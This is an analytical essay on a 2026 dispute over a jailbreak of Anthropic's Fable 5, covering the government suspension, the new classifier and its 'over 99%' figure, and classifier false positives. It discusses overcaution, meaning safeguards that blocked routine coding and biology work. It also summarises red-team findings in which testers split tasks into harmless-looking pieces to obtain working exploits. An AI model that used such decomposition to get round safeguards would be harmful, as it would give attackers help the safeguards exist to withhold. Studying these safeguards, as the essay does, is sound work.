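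Using the technique on vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find would settle this. If Fable 5 still refused or failed, the gap was minor, but if it succeeded, the officials were right to worry. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes only the tests on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of what the researchers obtained, but there is much less evidence about what someone else could have obtained.

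Evidence of real misuse would also have mattered. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

On 26 June, two weeks after the order, CNAS wrote that the attack's severity was still contested. It concluded that the episode showed the problem with having no institutionalised process, since no agreed body had reproduced the attack and judged the risk before the government acted. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process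 set out in law.

### The new classifier

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government let a first group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

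In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes a mistaken block much less annoying than a refusal would. It also limits what the fix achieves, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities. Someone who repeats Amazon's request may still get a similar answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The new classifier mainly helps against people who would use the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

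The price was more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and this work belongs to the one that the classifiers are not supposed to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
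| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes and the safety margin |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers had reached behaviour in the safety margin, roughly the third row. To close that gap, Anthropic accepted more mistakes in the fourth row. It expected these false positives and warned users about them when it announced the model's return, whereas McAfee's testing had missed the fault in its update. But Anthropic didn't say how much more often the classifier would be wrong, so customers couldn't tell from the announcement whether to expect one more interruption a month or several a day.

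Some users found the safeguards disruptive. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions harmless requests that set them off and sessions that stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Neither report separates the effect of the emergency classifier from that of the wide safety margin at launch.

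### What "over 99%" measures

The figure is the share of attempts using one known technique that the new classifier stops. It doesn't measure the share of all jailbreaks the classifier stops or how many harmless requests it blocks. Press coverage such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure from Anthropic's announcement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

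Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made. Under the 3/n bound, about 300 independent attempts without a miss would have been enough to support the figure. A company like Anthropic can easily run that many, so the figure is credible if the attempts were varied enough.

The announcement also omits the share of attempts that the old classifier stopped, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If the old classifier stopped 90% of attempts, the new one lets through less than a tenth as many, but if the old one stopped almost none, the new one lets through about a hundredth as many.

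The largest uncertainty is how well the update works against new variants of known attacks. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, further training reduced the success of familiar attacks far more than that of new variants. An attacker who learns that a technique no longer works will try a variant next, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, which reduces this risk. It also helps that a provider that keeps the traffic can easily notice 100 blocked requests from one account.

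Researchers from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". This is some outside reassurance, but the announcement includes no test results. Because the same description covers both versions, customers also can't tell from it how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

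### A slower update for biology

On 7 August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. At launch the classifier had blocked almost all biology requests, because making it more precise would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

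Anthropic reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (Opus 5 by the time of the update), so the update did little to help professional biologists.

The two updates suggest that time for careful definitions and expert advice makes a classifier more precise, but comparing them isn't a fair test of how speed affects precision. The biology classifier initially blocked nearly everything, so many of its mistakes were easy to correct. The cybersecurity classifier had to become stricter to stop a particular technique, and Anthropic needed the government to lift its order. Anthropic also didn't publish how many dangerous biology requests each version misses, and a large fall in fallbacks is an improvement only if that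 number stayed about the same.

Anthropic could also take its time because leaving the old classifier running didn't give anyone access to dangerous help, though every extra week inconvenienced people with harmless questions. A provider that expects to need more precise rules can therefore launch with broad ones, as long as it then narrows them.

### Fable 5.1 and wider access

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives. These measures differ because an intervention can also be a correct block.

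The distinction matters here because Anthropic changed its policy as well as its classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Anthropic still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers need more often because they usually lack the source code. Some of the 60% may therefore be requests that Anthropic used to block deliberately and now allows. The rest would come from the classifier making fewer mistakes on defensive work such as secure coding and fixing known vulnerabilities.

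The policy change is consistent with Anthropic's argument in the June dispute that finding such vulnerabilities was routine defensive work. Less than 12 weeks after the government's order, the company openly permitted much of the behaviour that had prompted the order. It still blocks the writing of working exploits, so it has not permitted everything in Amazon's report.

Fable 5.1 appears to resist attacks about as well as Fable 5 did. The two models performed similarly in Anthropic's main internal test, in which an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model and can go back and try another approach whenever the safeguards block it. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted behaviour and that the other ten came from splitting a task into pieces that looked harmless. Four of those ten led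 to a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help.

Fable 5.1 still triggers its cybersecurity safeguards more often than Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model. Axios also lists 85% fewer biology interventions among the improvements, but that reduction probably came from the August update, since Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to the system card.

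Anthropic has also widened access without loosening the classifiers. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service, available to business customers from 21 August, in which Mythos 5 scans their own code and returns a list of vulnerabilities and suggested repairs. Customers can't give the model their own instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This partly avoids the difficulty of judging requests by their wording, but it helps only with tasks that someone has built a tool for.

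### Judging the response step by step

The public record covers some parts of the June update much better than others:

| Step | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Both sides' views of the reported results | How the technique performed on harder targets, and whether attackers used it |
| Choice of fix | A full suspension, then a retrained classifier | Whether Anthropic offered a narrower temporary measure |
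| Testing | Over 99% of attempts blocked, tests by CAISI, more false positives in coding | The number and variety of attempts, the false positive rate, CAISI's results |
| Staging | Return to users worldwide on 1 July, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow | Whether the classifier went through shadow mode, a canary or rings |
| Rollback | Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8 | What would have triggered a rollback, and to which version |

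The urgency of the update depended on what the jailbreak let attackers do. If weaker models could already do the same things, the jailbreak caused almost no additional harm per hour, and a normal staged release would have been fast enough. If it gave attackers the full abilities of Mythos, restricting access at once was reasonable. Nobody could have determined which was true in 90 minutes, so both sides needed a temporary measure that would hold while they tested the technique.

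**Choice of fix.** Retraining was impossible by the deadline, since even Sangfor's automated process takes 16 hours. A text signature would have been a poor stopgap because the requests resembled ordinary defensive work. Anthropic could have offered to send Opus 4.8 every request that seemed related to software vulnerabilities. That would have caught a lot of legitimate programming, but even if it had doubled the number of sessions with a fallback, about 90% of sessions would have been unaffected. It is unclear whether officials would have accepted this. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Once the order arrived, a narrower filter no longer helped, because the order restricted who could use the model, not what they could ask.

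The suspension did help the repair in one way. Nobody could use the jailbreak while Fable 5 was off, so Anthropic could train and test for more than two weeks without leaving users or the public exposed. But the suspension also stopped all the sessions that had nothing to do with security, which was far out of proportion to a jailbreak as minor as Anthropic describes.

**Testing.** The suspension also removed the live traffic that shadow mode needs. Anthropic still had stored requests from the first few days, which it could keep until at least 9 July under its 30-day rule. Replaying those through the old and new classifiers would have shown roughly how many coding requests only the new one blocked. Anthropic knew before the release that the new classifier blocked more coding requests, so it must have measured the effect somehow. Publishing the result would have helped customers decide whether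 to move their programming work back to Fable 5.

An ordinary canary release would have put 1% of users on the new classifier and left 99% on the old one, which the government was unlikely to accept. Anthropic could instead have restored access in stages, so that users still waiting would have had no access to the model rather than access with a weak guardrail. The announcement promised that the model would return to users everywhere on 1 July, which doesn't rule out a few hours of staging that day. The earlier return of Mythos 5 could not serve as a canary for the new classifier because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

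**Rollback.** Restoring the old classifier would have reopened the reported gap and might have led the government to reimpose its order. If the new classifier had blocked far too much, it would have been safer for Anthropic to loosen the threshold or issue a correction for the affected customers. The fallback to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, made either step less necessary because people whose requests were wrongly blocked could usually keep working. Anthropic promised on 30 June to reduce the false positives but set no date, and the 60% cut came two months later with Fable 5.1.
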